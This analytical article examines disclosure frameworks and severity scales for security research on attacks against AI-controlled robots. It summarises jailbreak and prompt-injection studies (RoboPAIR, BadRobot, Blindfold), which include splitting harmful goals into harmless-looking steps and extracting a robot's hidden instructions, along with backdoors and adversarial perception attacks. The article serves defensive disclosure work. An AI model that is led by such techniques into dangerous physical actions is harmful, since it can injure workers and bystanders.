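# Disclosure frameworks for security research on attacks against robots and embodied AI

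## Attacks on robots and the decision to disclose them

A disclosure framework is a set of criteria for deciding whom to tell about a security vulnerability, when to tell them and how much to publish. Software security has long had such frameworks, but very few exist specifically for embodied AI, meaning AI systems that act through a physical body such as a robot arm, humanoid, vehicle or drone. A researcher who publishes a way to make a robot move dangerously may inform the robot's maker, who needs to know, but also an attacker who could use it to injure someone.

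Some of these machines are already at work. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* cites BMW's report that the Figure 02 humanoid helped produce more than 30,000 X3 cars, and Sellafield, a British nuclear site, is deploying four-legged robots to reduce human exposure during decommissioning. Many other autonomous machines do not yet run on the AI models that researchers have learned to attack. The 1,800 or more driverless haul trucks in Australian mines use classical control software, according to Failure-First, a small AI safety project in Tasmania, which expects attacks on AI models to become relevant to the trucks within two to five years.

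### How a model drives a robot

Early industrial arms repeated fixed trajectories under handwritten rules, which made them limited and predictable. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo et al., 2026) traces the change from those machines to current robots, in which a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) interprets what a person wants and works out what the robot should do.

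Engineers connect the model to the robot's body in two main ways. In one, a language model works as a planner. It breaks an instruction such as "clear the table" into steps, each of which calls a ready-made skill such as grasping. A conventional controller then turns the skill into motor commands. In the other, a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and language instructions directly into robot movements.

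Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write both designs as one loop:

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

Here u is the user's task, mₜ the conversation history and any stored or retrieved information, and oₜ the raw data from cameras and other sensors at time t. From these the system builds a structured picture of the world (sₜ), reasons about it (hₜ), forms a plan (pₜ) and issues an action (aₜ). The action changes the state of the robot (r) and then that of its surroundings (x), which the sensors detect at the next step. A VLA may never expose s, h or p to an observer. This matters for defence because a safety check can inspect a planner's list of steps before the arm moves, but a VLA may provide only the movement.

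When a chatbot answers a forbidden question, someone still has to read the answer, obtain materials and act, but a robot's output is itself a physical action. Failure-First estimates that the time between a successful attack and physical movement is typically under a second in current industrial control loops. It cites Blindfold, a 2026 study in which 18 of 20 attack sequences on a real robot arm produced the physical outcome the researchers intended, with harmless objects standing in for dangerous ones.

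### Where attacks enter

Liu and colleagues sort 58 attack records into twelve entry points, each being the first part of the loop that the attacker corrupts. They chose this method because one technique can enter at several places. The entry point also gives someone deciding whom to notify a first clue to who could close it.

The most direct way to attack a robot is to speak or type to it through the channel its owner uses, choosing words that get the model past its safety training (a jailbreak). For the attack to work, the model has to accept the request, the planner has to turn it into workable steps, and the body has to be able to carry them out. Many attacks succeed in text but fail physically because the arm cannot reach or a collision limit stops it, so a researcher who counts every non-refusal as a success overstates the danger. Malicious text can also reach the model through stored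 memories and retrieved documents. Only 2 of the 58 records cover that route directly, although a poisoned memory can recur across many tasks.

Robots also take in text and objects from the places where they work. A camera can read a printed sign correctly, but the model may then wrongly treat the text as a command. To prevent this, the robot needs a rule about whose words count as orders. A specially patterned sticker instead distorts what the model perceives, so the robot needs perception that holds up under distortion. Attacks on raw sensor data appear in 29 of the 58 records. They can do more damage in a robot than in an ordinary image classifier because a misperception alters the robot's movement, which alters the next camera view, and the error can grow.

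An attacker can also compromise a robot before deployment by planting a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen phrase, object or situation triggers it. The attacker does this by tampering with training data or with a model file that other developers download and build on. Good backdoors are designed to leave ordinary performance intact, so a robot can pass its normal tests and still have one.

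The remaining route is closer to conventional hacking. Robots depend on drivers, network links, cloud services and middleware such as ROS (the Robot Operating System), which passes messages between a robot's components. An intruder who controls one of these may be able to send false messages or commands without tampering with the AI model. When robots work in groups, a compromised robot can also send false information to the others.

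These counts describe where researchers have looked, and Liu and colleagues caution that they do not show how often attackers use each route. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, adds that failures spread from one stage to the next, so a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous action. The company that supplied the vision model may therefore not be the company whose robot hits someone.

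### Flaws a maker can fix, and weaknesses without a patch

How a researcher should disclose a finding depends heavily on whether anyone can repair it.

An implementation flaw is a specific error in a product's software or hardware that its maker can fix. According to the blog theproductionagent, popular Unitree robots had a hard-coded key, a secret written directly into the software, that let attackers take full control of the robots via Bluetooth. The maker can remove the key and ship an update.

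A structural weakness follows from how a class of models works, and no single patch removes it. Failure-First gives the example of an instruction that is harmless while a robot is handling foam blocks but could be fatal when the same robot is operating a hydraulic press. This is a benign-instruction attack, which Failure-First calls a semantically benign attack (SBA), in which an ordinary, harmless-sounding instruction is dangerous because of the robot's surroundings. A filter that checks only the wording would either block the robot's ordinary work or fail to prevent the danger at the press.

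Ma and colleagues make much the same point in their survey. They argue that a sensible instruction can still lead to a collision because reasoning in language leaves out force, friction and timing, and because the same action can be safe in one physical state and hazardous in another. They conclude that checking an action once, before the robot carries it out, is fundamentally insufficient.

Some weaknesses fall in between. A developer may be able to reduce a model's weakness by retraining it, but this is expensive and may take much longer than an ordinary patch. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security firm Mindgard takes retraining time into account when a developer asks for an extension, provided the developer protects users in the meantime with measures such as filters.

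### Coordinated disclosure and what it assumes

The dominant approach in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. A coordinator, a body that passes reports between finders and vendors, may help. One of these is CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process into six phases:

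1. **Discovery.** A researcher finds a vulnerability.
2. **Reporting.** The researcher reports it to the vendor or, if necessary, to a coordinator.
3. **Validation and prioritisation.** The recipient checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against others.
4. **Remediation.** The vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a software patch.
5. **Public awareness.** The participants publish the vulnerability together with the plan for remedying it.
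6. **Deployment.** The organisations that use the product apply the remedy.

Throughout the disclosure process, each participant repeatedly asks what to do with the information, then who else needs it. This order is meant to avoid public warnings that offer no course of action, which CERT/CC cautions can give attackers the advantage until one is available.

The sequence works best when the vendor is identifiable, a fix is possible, and defenders have time to deploy it before attackers exploit the flaw. A robot controlled by a shared AI model may meet none of these conditions.

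Several robot makers may build on the same backbone, the pretrained vision-language model inside a VLA. Failure-First argues that a weakness in the backbone leaves no single vendor to notify. Its *Cross-Embodiment Vulnerability Policy Brief* notes that no standard benchmark tests whether an attack on one robot transfers to another, so it may also be unclear which robots share the weakness.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because ordinary software also combines components from many suppliers, and CERT/CC has guidance for cases that involve several of them. AI researchers can also report flaws through a tool called FLARE-AI. 49 experts from 32 organisations contributed to the paper behind it, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). FLARE-AI can pass reports to CERT/CC's platform, where staff review them and, if warranted,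 arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes.

A coordinator could reach every one of those companies and still have no patch to offer them. To stop benign-instruction attacks, a developer would need a model that reasons about physical consequences, and evaluators would need tests that recognise the danger. Failure-First describes both as open research problems with no assured timeline. Defenders can still act on a warning about these attacks, although Failure-First writes that they cannot. CERT/CC accepts remedies other than patches, and Failure-First's own work on disclosure elsewhere counts limits on how a robot operates as a partial mitigation. For example, a factory can reduce the danger without repairing the model by keeping its language-driven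 robot away from the press.

Failure-First estimates that defenders need weeks or months to retrain a model or install a filter, while an attacker with access to the same model and a robot could reproduce a published technique in hours. It offers no measurements for either figure, and an attacker without a suitable robot would take longer, but it is plausible that attackers can move faster than defenders. The concern extends well beyond robots. CPO Magazine reports that new government guidance on disclosure came out as organisations were facing the prospect of attackers who use AI tools to find flaws at "machine speed".

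### The Failure-First proposals and their standing

In 2026 Failure-First published several proposals for cases that coordinated disclosure handles badly. The earliest, SRDA, rates an attack family (attacks that share one mechanism) on severity, reproducibility, defensibility and asymmetry (whether disclosure helps defenders or attackers more). A later revision, SRDEA, adds a rating for whether current evaluation methods can detect the attack. The urgency score (U) calculates how urgently to disclose a finding. *The D-Score* introduces a 0-to-12 scale for how risky disclosure would be. The project intends the two scores to be used together, since a finding can be both urgent to disclose and dangerous to disclose in full.

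These are one person's proposals, produced largely with AI. The project's only human researcher is Adrian Wedd, who has a background in Greenpeace's Actions unit and in cybersecurity. Failure-First states on its team page that every other named member is a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a standing brief and a name borrowed from *Doctor Who*. Wedd reviews the findings and takes responsibility for everything the project publishes. The reports credit work to "Clara Oswald" or "Yasmin Khan", and the D-Score document attributes the score to "a researcher assessing her own project's outputs", so a reader who had not seen the team page could easily picture a group of specialists checking one another's work. The D-Score procedure calls for an independent reviewer alongside the researcher who made the finding, but two sessions of the same AI system working under one person's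 direction would have little independence from each other.

The proposals also appear to have had no outside scrutiny. In May 2026, the introduction to Failure-First's *Papers & Submissions* mentioned "peer-reviewed papers", but the list consisted of drafts, conference submissions in progress and preprints, with none marked as accepted. None of the listed papers is mainly about the disclosure proposals. Four web searches and two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no outside citation, review or adoption of the proposals, though such a small search could have missed something. Failure-First's *Draft Standards Language*, a separate document on robot safety requirements, states that no standards body has adopted it.

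According to the project, different analysts could reach different SRDA ratings for the same attacks, and nobody has measured whether two people would give a finding the same D-Score. The project also describes its urgency formula as "illustrative, not validated". The proposals are still worth examining because they directly address physical harm and missing patches, but they need to be checked against established methods from software, automotive and industrial security.

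A researcher would first rate the worst physical harm a finding could cause, then how much expertise and access an attacker would need, what defences exist and whether anyone could detect the attack. The researcher would use these ratings to judge whether disclosure would help attackers or defenders more. The researcher can then assign a disclosure tier, a category that sets how much of the finding to release and to whom, and compare it with a numerical score. After that, the researcher would notify the people who can act on the finding and decide what to publish.

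## Rating the worst physical harm

The first SRDA rating is severity, the worst physical harm someone could cause by reproducing the attack. Failure-First sets three levels: low for property damage, medium for recoverable injury, and high for life-threatening or fatal injury. The researcher assumes the most dangerous plausible deployment. An attack tested only on soft objects in a laboratory therefore gets a high rating if customers use the same robot around machinery that could kill someone.

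This is a sensible precaution, because researchers usually test attacks in conditions they have made safe. But it also raises nearly every rating. Failure-First rated six of 13 attack families high, seven medium and none low. Almost any attack that changes how a robot moves could injure someone in some workplace, so in practice the scale has two levels.

Some of the medium ratings are hard to reconcile with the rule, which requires researchers to assume the worst plausible case. For example, trajectory alteration, in which an attacker changes the points a robot moves through, is rated medium, but the altered path could kill someone if the robot were holding a blade. Failure-First calls the ratings the author's judgment. It justifies them by discussing defences, novelty and attacker skill, but never describes an injury. The choice between medium and high may matter a good deal, since all seven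 medium families are in the project's least restrictive disclosure tier and all six high ones are in the two stricter tiers.

### Which deployments are plausible

In Failure-First's example of the foam blocks and the hydraulic press, the press makes the rating high. But someone could install almost any general-purpose arm beside a press, and if that possibility counts, every attack on such an arm would rate high. The rating depends on what counts as "plausible", which Failure-First does not define.

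Established methods use similar wording but give more guidance. FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), analysts should assume the "reasonable worst-case impact" across deployments and count only outcomes they are confident an attacker could achieve. Under CERT/CC's *Safety Impact*, a supplier should know how its immediate customers commonly use its software. The supplier does not have to trace every later use, but it should still consider common ones.

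A researcher could borrow from both. The press is a plausible setting if the maker sells the arm for press work or a factory already uses one that way, but not if the arm is a desktop teaching kit that cannot reach or operate a press. These tests require only product brochures, manuals and a few questions to the maker, and they would stop a researcher from inventing a lethal setting for every finding.

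Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, car-safety engineers instead rate each hazardous event separately for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3) (LDRA, *ISO/SAE 21434 Software Certification for Automotive Cybersecurity*). In the press example, severity would stay at the top of its range. Exposure would depend on how often the arm works there with a person in reach, and controllability would depend on whether that person could get clear in time.

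SRDA does not rate exposure separately. The researcher has to decide whether use at a press is plausible, and a later reader who sees "high" cannot tell how common the dangerous setting is. Naming the setting beside the rating, as in "low with foam blocks, high at a press", would fix much of this.

The researcher also needs to rate the result of the whole attack. Ma and colleagues point out that individually safe actions can be dangerous in combination. An arm might safely move a guard aside and later safely start a machine, but together the two actions leave a worker exposed.

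### Levels based on robot safety limits

ISO/TS 15066 is a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. It covers both transient contact, such as a blow from which the person can recoil, and quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps part of the body. For transient contact, an annex relates the robot's speed to limits on force or pressure. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the calculation uses the effective mass, the contact area and the stiffness of the body. An engineer can therefore work out whether a particular blow is within the limits.

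Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, drew on the specification to define three levels of safety violation for robots controlled by VLAs:

- **Critical:** a robot using a hazardous tool, such as a knife, comes closer to a person than a set distance.
- **Dangerous:** the arm or the object it carries moves too fast while sharing space with a person, or the gripper lets go at the wrong time.
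- **Risky:** the robot hits something it should avoid, with no person directly present.

A simulator can check these conditions automatically, for example by measuring the distance between the knife and the person in an apple-cutting task. Two researchers who agree on the thresholds should get the same answer, which is an advantage over SRDA.

The levels are only a rough guide to injury, because they depend on which limit the robot breaks. A knife that passes close to someone without touching them counts as a critical violation, while hot tea that scalds someone counts only as a dangerous one. An arm that slowly traps a hand against a table may hold no hazardous tool and break no speed limit, so neither of the top two levels clearly covers it. The force and pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 would be more relevant to that case, but Huang and colleagues did not base their levels on them.

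To test attacks against these levels, the team built nine tabletop scenarios in simulation, three for each level, and generated 2,400 sequences of images and actions. The robot was a Franka Panda arm with seven joints. The attack altered the camera images and left the instruction unchanged, so a robot told to cut an apple could move its knife towards a person. The team attacked two models, Baku and ACT, and ran 20 test sequences per scenario. Averaging the results for the individual tasks gives these success rates:

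| Level | Baku | ACT | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 83% | 60% | 72% |
| Dangerous | 60% | 43% | 52% |
| Risky | 53% | 47% | 50% |

The paper's introduction gives different averages: 52% for critical, 67% for dangerous and 50% for risky. The first two do not match the results for the individual tasks, which are the better guide because a reader can check the arithmetic. Those results ranged from 10% to 100% across tasks, so an average over three tasks is a poor predictor of the result for a fourth.

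The researchers then tried the apple-cutting attack on a real UR3 arm. In 4 of 10 trials the arm turned the knife towards a nearby person and approached them. The team had applied the attack to recorded sequences and replayed the resulting movements, so the trials show that a real arm can carry out the dangerous motion. They are weaker evidence that the attack would work on a robot responding to a live camera.

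An attack's success rate should not change its severity rating. An attack that brings a knife to someone's throat one time in ten has the same worst harm as one that does so every time. Huang and colleagues likewise advise against comparing success rates across their levels.

Two benchmarks describe harm in other ways. *RoboJailBench* (2026) sorts the consequences of attacks into 18 categories, drawing on ISO/TS 15066, the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, accident reports and Asimov's laws of robotics. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) divides injuries into four grades: those that need no treatment, those that need medical treatment such as stitches, those that need hospital or emergency care, and those that threaten life. A researcher could use these grades to divide SRDA's medium level, which covers both a cut that needs stitches and an injury that needs a hospital stay.

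### Severity in cars and software

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, has engineers rate the harm an attack could do to road users. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists four categories of harm: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Each gets its own rating of negligible, moderate, major or severe. Engineers must derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), and they rate the feasibility of the attack separately. Rating each category separately prevents a large financial loss from making an attack look physically dangerous.

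CERT/CC's safety-impact levels belong to SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a method for deciding how to respond to a vulnerability. They take their injury definitions from IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic control systems:

| SSVC level | Physical harm |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at worst |
| Marginal | Major injuries to one or more people |
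| Critical | Loss of life |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths |

SSVC is the only scale compared here that has separate ratings for one death and several. But an analyst can also assign an SSVC level based on just one other kind of harm, such as environmental, financial or psychological harm. One condition for "catastrophic" is the total loss of the cyber-physical system, meaning the machine and the software that controls it. Read literally, this condition gives an attack that destroys a single robot arm in an empty room the same rating as one that kills several people. A researcher who uses SSVC to describe danger to people should therefore state that the rating is based only on the physical-harm definitions.

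CVSS version 4 uses the same injury categories but reduces them to a single threshold, a major injury to at least one person. A product's supplier can mark safety as "present" or "negligible" in an optional field that does not affect the score. An organisation that uses the product can instead enter "Safety" as the effect on other systems or people, a value that ranks above "high" and can raise the score.

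In both places, a crushed hand and a dozen deaths get the same value. The people who need this information may also never see it. FIRST notes that product makers and public vulnerability databases typically publish only the base score, which includes neither safety value. A factory manager who looks up a flaw in a robot may therefore find a score that doesn't reflect the risk of injury. If the supplier leaves the optional field blank, the flaw may still be dangerous.

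### A score made for robots

Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Open Standard for Assessing the Severity of Robot Security Vulnerabilities*, proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) because they thought CVSS version 3 underrated physical danger. CVSS 3 adds a score for how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw to a score for its impact. The impact part depends on the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), or roughly whether the attacker can read data, change it or stop the system. RVSS adds a safety value, H:

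impact base = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A) + 1.2 × H

H is 0.35 if the flaw could harm people, 0.15 if it could harm only the robot's surroundings, and 0 if there is no danger or the danger is unknown. When the flaw affects only the component that contains it, the analyst multiplies the result by 6.42, so possible harm to people adds 6.42 × 1.2 × 0.35, or about 2.7 points, and possible harm to the surroundings adds about 1.2. The total cannot exceed 10. RVSS also raises the score of older flaws and gives more detailed values for how an attacker reaches the robot.

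The authors compared the two systems on four cases:

| Case | CVSS 3 | RVSS | Main reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotis educational robots accept commands without checking who sent them | 9.1 | 7.7 | Harder access outweighs possible damage to surroundings |
| VGo telepresence robot accepts injected commands | 8.8 | 10.0 | Age of the flaw and possible damage to surroundings |
| Universal Robots arms allow a remote takeover | 10.0 | 10.0 | Already at the maximum |
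| ROS 2 middleware fault | 0 | 5.9 | Possible harm to people |

The middleware case is the best argument for RVSS. The fault's CVSS score was zero because the middleware itself lost no data or function, even though it was assumed that the fault could let an attacker take control of a robot.

The other results are less convincing. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues describe the VGo as a slow-moving machine that presents little danger, but it gets the same score as industrial arms whose safety mechanisms an attacker could disable. RVSS combines ease of attack with harm, so an easy attack on a fairly harmless robot can get the maximum score. Giving unknown danger a value of zero is also a poor choice, because a researcher who has not looked into the danger gets the same score as one who has ruled it out.

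### One finding on six scales

Suppose a researcher finds that an ordinary instruction makes a VLA-controlled arm start its next task too early. In the laboratory the arm moves foam blocks with nobody nearby. In a factory the same arm operates a hydraulic press, and the worst plausible outcome is the death of one worker. The six scales would rate the two settings roughly as follows:

| Scale | Foam blocks | Hydraulic press |
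|---|---|---|
| SRDA severity | Low | High |
| ANNIE | Risky if the arm hits something, otherwise no violation | Critical if the press counts as the arm's tool |
| ISO/SAE 21434, safety | Negligible | Severe |
| SSVC, physical harm | Negligible | Critical |
| CVSS 4 safety values | Negligible | "Present" from the supplier, "Safety" from the factory |
| RVSS | 6.2 (medium) | 8.9 (high) |

SRDA's rule would give the whole finding the high rating, because the rating is based only on the most dangerous plausible setting. The ISO/SAE 21434 rating applies only by analogy, because the standard covers road users, not press operators.

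ANNIE's written definition covers hazardous tools in a space shared with people, but its formula measures the distance from the arm's gripper to the person. If the arm started the press with its gripper two metres from the worker, the press closing on the worker would not count as a violation under the formula.

The SSVC rating is one step below the top because only one person is at risk. CVSS 4 would give the same values if the worst outcome were a broken arm.

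The RVSS figures are for a newly found flaw that is easy to exploit with local access and requires no special privileges or help from anyone else. An attacker can use it to corrupt the arm's actions, but it leaks no data and does not shut the arm down. Ease of attack contributes 2.5 points and impact 3.6, and RVSS rounds the total up to 6.2. Possible harm to people adds 2.7, bringing the score to 8.9. CVSS 3 would give 6.2 in both settings. Even the foam-block arm gets a medium score because an attacker can still corrupt its actions.

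SSVC's physical-harm definitions are probably the most useful of the six for a disclosure decision. They describe injuries in words a factory manager or regulator can understand, and they separate the cases a researcher most needs to tell apart. SRDA could adopt them without changing its other three ratings.

### Fleets and permanent injuries

These scales mainly describe what happens when one attack succeeds against one machine. If a thousand robots use the same model, a weakness in it may affect all of them. But an attacker would still have to get an instruction or an altered image to each robot, and each would have to be somewhere it could hurt someone. A shared update channel is worse, because an intruder who controls it could change the behaviour of every connected robot at once.

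Cars have a similar problem with secret keys. Breier and Hou describe an attacker who buys a spare part and studies it in a laboratory for as long as necessary. The attacker can use that one part to extract any secret that is identical across vehicles, so sharing a key across a fleet puts every vehicle in it at risk.

CVSS leaves the number of affected customers out of its score. Two optional fields record whether an attacker can automate the attack across many targets and how much one successful attack would let them control, but neither changes the score. CERT/CC says that a supplier whose software has many uses may need to estimate the combined safety impact across those uses, which should be at least as high as the most severe credible case. It leaves the method of combining the impacts to future work.

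In SRDA, an attack's ability to transfer between robots counts towards reproducibility. Failure-First also rates cross-embodiment transfer, the family of attacks that carry over from one kind of robot to another, as high in severity because it multiplies the effect of other attacks. But an attack that could kill one person is already rated high, so the rating doesn't distinguish it from one that also works on other kinds of robot. To show the difference, a researcher can estimate how many robots are exposed and say whether an attacker could reach them all at once.

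SRDA's medium level covers recoverable injuries and its high level covers threats to life, so neither covers a worker permanently losing the use of a hand. At a press, that injury may well be more likely than death. SSVC would probably count it as a major injury, the same as a broken arm that heals in two months. CVSS has an optional "Recovery" field, but it describes how the system's services recover, so if a robot arm crushed someone's hand and then restarted by itself, the field would be set to "automatic".

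How quickly an injury becomes unavoidable also matters. *HomeSafe-Bench* marks a "point of no return" in each dangerous action, after which harm is highly probable, and sets the deadline for intervention 200 milliseconds earlier. A researcher could report the time between the first unsafe movement and that deadline. If this interval is shorter than a person's reaction time, a supervisor with an emergency stop button is unlikely to prevent the injury.

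## Rating the expertise and access an attacker needs

SRDA's second rating, reproducibility, describes the expertise and resources an attacker would need to repeat an attack. A high rating means the attack is easy to repeat. Failure-First tells researchers to consider whether the attacker needs the model's weights (the numbers a developer sets during training) or can just send it requests, whether the attacker needs to know about robotics, and whether the attack works unchanged on other models and robots.

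The levels run from low to very high, but Failure-First explains them only through examples. It rates benign-instruction attacks very high because an attacker only needs to be near the robot and use ordinary language. It rates three of the other attack families high, seven medium and two low. One of the families rated low requires the attacker to train a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use.

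Failure-First gives its other low rating to attacks that alter the robot's surroundings, on the grounds that they require physical access. This rating is harder to defend, because someone close enough to speak to a robot can often also move an object in front of it. Being nearby should therefore count the same way in both families of attack.

The very high rating also does not account for the attacker's need to know when an ordinary instruction would be dangerous. At a hydraulic press, this means knowing when a worker's hands are inside. A press operator with no technical training could judge this more easily than an AI specialist who has never seen the factory.

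The D-Score has four levels for the same idea, which Failure-First defines by who could repeat the attack using the disclosed information:

| Level | Who could reproduce the attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody, without expertise, equipment or context that the disclosure leaves out |
| 1 | A specialist in robotics or machine-learning security, with moderate effort |
| 2 | A technically competent non-specialist, such as a software engineer, with public tools |
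| 3 | Anyone who can send requests to the model |

Levels 0 and 1 of the D-Score overlap, since an attack at either level may require a specialist, but the definitions are still clearer than SRDA's. SRDA rates the technique, while the D-Score rates what a particular disclosure would let people do. The same attack might get a 1 if the researcher publishes a summary and a 3 if they publish the working prompts.

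### Adding up an attacker's effort

Evaluators who certify the security of IT products use a more explicit measure called attack potential. Under the evaluation method of Common Criteria (2022), an international certification scheme, they record how much time, expertise, product knowledge, opportunity for access and equipment an attacker needs to exploit each vulnerability. They then decide whether the product withstands an attacker of a set strength. At one of the stricter levels of testing, a product fails if someone with less than "high" attack potential could exploit it.

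ISO/SAE 21434 includes the same five factors in one of its example methods. Breier and Hou list the points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
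| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

The analyst adds the points. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *SoK* (2024), a study of cameras in autonomous vehicles, describes bespoke equipment as equipment that has to be specially produced.

Suppose the arm at the press refuses any openly dangerous request, so an attacker tries to get the same result through a series of harmless-looking steps. The first person to do this needs expert skill and up to six months to develop a method. Once someone publishes a working tool, a follower with some technical skill needs a week to adapt it. The attacker also has to know the timing of the press, which the factory shares only with staff and contractors. An employee can easily reach the arm, but an outsider would have to get into the building. The levels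 below are estimates for this example.

| Factor | First attacker, an employee | Follower, an employee | Follower, an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **8** | **17** |
| **Feasibility** | **Very low** | **High** | **Medium** |

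The arm, the press and the weakness are the same in all three columns. Breier and Hou found the same pattern when they rated four hardware attacks on car components. The ratings of three attacks depended on whether the attacker was the first or a follower and how much access they had. One attack, using an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a security check, received all four possible ratings.

A single feasibility rating is therefore nearly meaningless unless the researcher says which attacker it describes. The guidance for smart-card evaluators addresses part of this problem. According to Breier and Hou, it separates the effort of creating an attack from the effort of repeating it once the method is known, a distinction ISO/SAE 21434 lacks. Robot security researchers should rate both, because the difference roughly measures how much work a detailed publication would save an attacker.

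The researcher should also say which points table they used. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* gives 10 points to an attack that takes up to six months, while another table gives it 17. If the attacker is proficient and every other factor is zero, the total is 13 with the first table and 20 with the second. The ISO/SAE 21434 scale rates 13 as high feasibility and 20 as low.

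### What attackers needed in experiments

Liu and colleagues describe four levels of access. A black-box attacker can only give the system inputs and observe the results, a gray-box attacker knows part of the design, and a white-box attacker has the model's weights or other internals. A system-level attacker can reach the robot's network, passwords or cloud services. Liu and colleagues treat physical proximity separately, and SRDA's choice between weights and requests does not cover it.

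In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested an automated attack, RoboPAIR, at three of these levels. They had white-box access to NVIDIA's Dolphins driving model, gray-box access to a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner, and black-box access to a Unitree Go2 robot dog that takes voice commands. In RoboPAIR, one language model writes requests, another judges whether the response is harmful, and a third checks that the robot could carry it out. The team allowed up to ten rounds.

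For each robot, the team tried seven harmful tasks five times each. They compared RoboPAIR with direct requests and with two kinds of simple fixed prompt that a person could write by hand:

| Target | Access | Direct request | Simple fixed prompts | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | White-box | 5 of 35 | 33 and 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal | Gray-box | 1 of 35 | 30 and 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
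| Go2 | Black-box | 3 of 35 | 31 and 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The attacker's level of access made almost no difference to the attack's success, and simple prompts worked nearly as well as RoboPAIR's automated search. Rating the attack by RoboPAIR's sophistication would therefore overstate the skill an attacker needs.

However, success did not always require physical action. For Dolphins, a dangerous driving plan in text counted, while the robot dog had to perform the action. The black-box test on the dog also involved preparation. The team got it to reveal its hidden instructions and used them to write the RoboPAIR prompts in advance.

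*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) assumes even less access. The attacker knows nothing about the model and can only speak to the robot, as any user might. The team tested two real robot arms controlled by GPT-4 Turbo, using five requests from each of seven categories of harm. The arms carried out about 69% of the malicious requests when the team used its attacks, compared with 23% when it asked directly. Some categories, such as fraud and hateful conduct, have little to do with injury, so the 69% does not measure how often the arms moved dangerously.

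In software tests, the team also tried 100 existing chatbot jailbreak prompts. These produced malicious actions only 1% to 14% of the time, depending on the type of prompt, which was less often than direct requests did. BadRobot's own methods reached 65% to 83% on the same model. In 2024, then, an attacker would probably have failed with chatbot prompts copied from the internet, but could succeed by adapting them to robots.

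*Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Blindfold, the attack that Failure-First cites as evidence of real-world danger. The attacker has no access to the target's internals and gets one attempt, but can observe the scene beforehand. A small language model on the attacker's own PC turns a harmful goal into a series of ordinary-looking actions, and a rule-based program checks that the robot could perform them.

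The team tested Blindfold with 20 harmful instructions on a real xArm 6 arm with a GPT-4o planner. Eighteen got past the safety checks, but the arm carried out only 12. Failure-First says that all 18 produced the intended physical outcome, which overstates the result by half. The team also gave the planner the objects' coordinates so that perception errors would not affect the test. An arm that had to locate the objects itself might have completed fewer than 12.

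In simulation, Blindfold got 93% of a larger set of 187 instructions past GPT-4o's safeguards, and the robot completed 78% of those, or about 72% of the full set. The attack also got past the safeguards in most attempts across four simulators and several ways of connecting a model to a robot, which is fairly good evidence that it transfers between setups.

That evidence does not cover VLAs. Dolphins outputs driving plans as text, and the other targets were language models used as planners. Huang, Yang and colleagues expect VLAs to have similar weaknesses but did not test any. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the success rates are a poor guide to current robots. The findings about the effort required are more durable. These attackers needed no access to model weights, and Blindfold needed only a PC and a view of the scene.

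### Physical access as a barrier

Zhang and colleagues write in their ethics statement that their attacks require "expert-level physical access to robots", which they call a significant barrier to misuse. This seems inconsistent with their own experiment, in which the attacker speaks to the robot like any other user, a situation they describe as quite common.

The statement lists three further conditions: carefully engineered prompts, a lack of basic safety monitoring, and surroundings that make the attack possible, such as a weapon within the robot's reach. The first is doubtful, since simple prompts worked well for Robey and colleagues. The third is already met when a robot works at a hydraulic press, because the press itself is dangerous.

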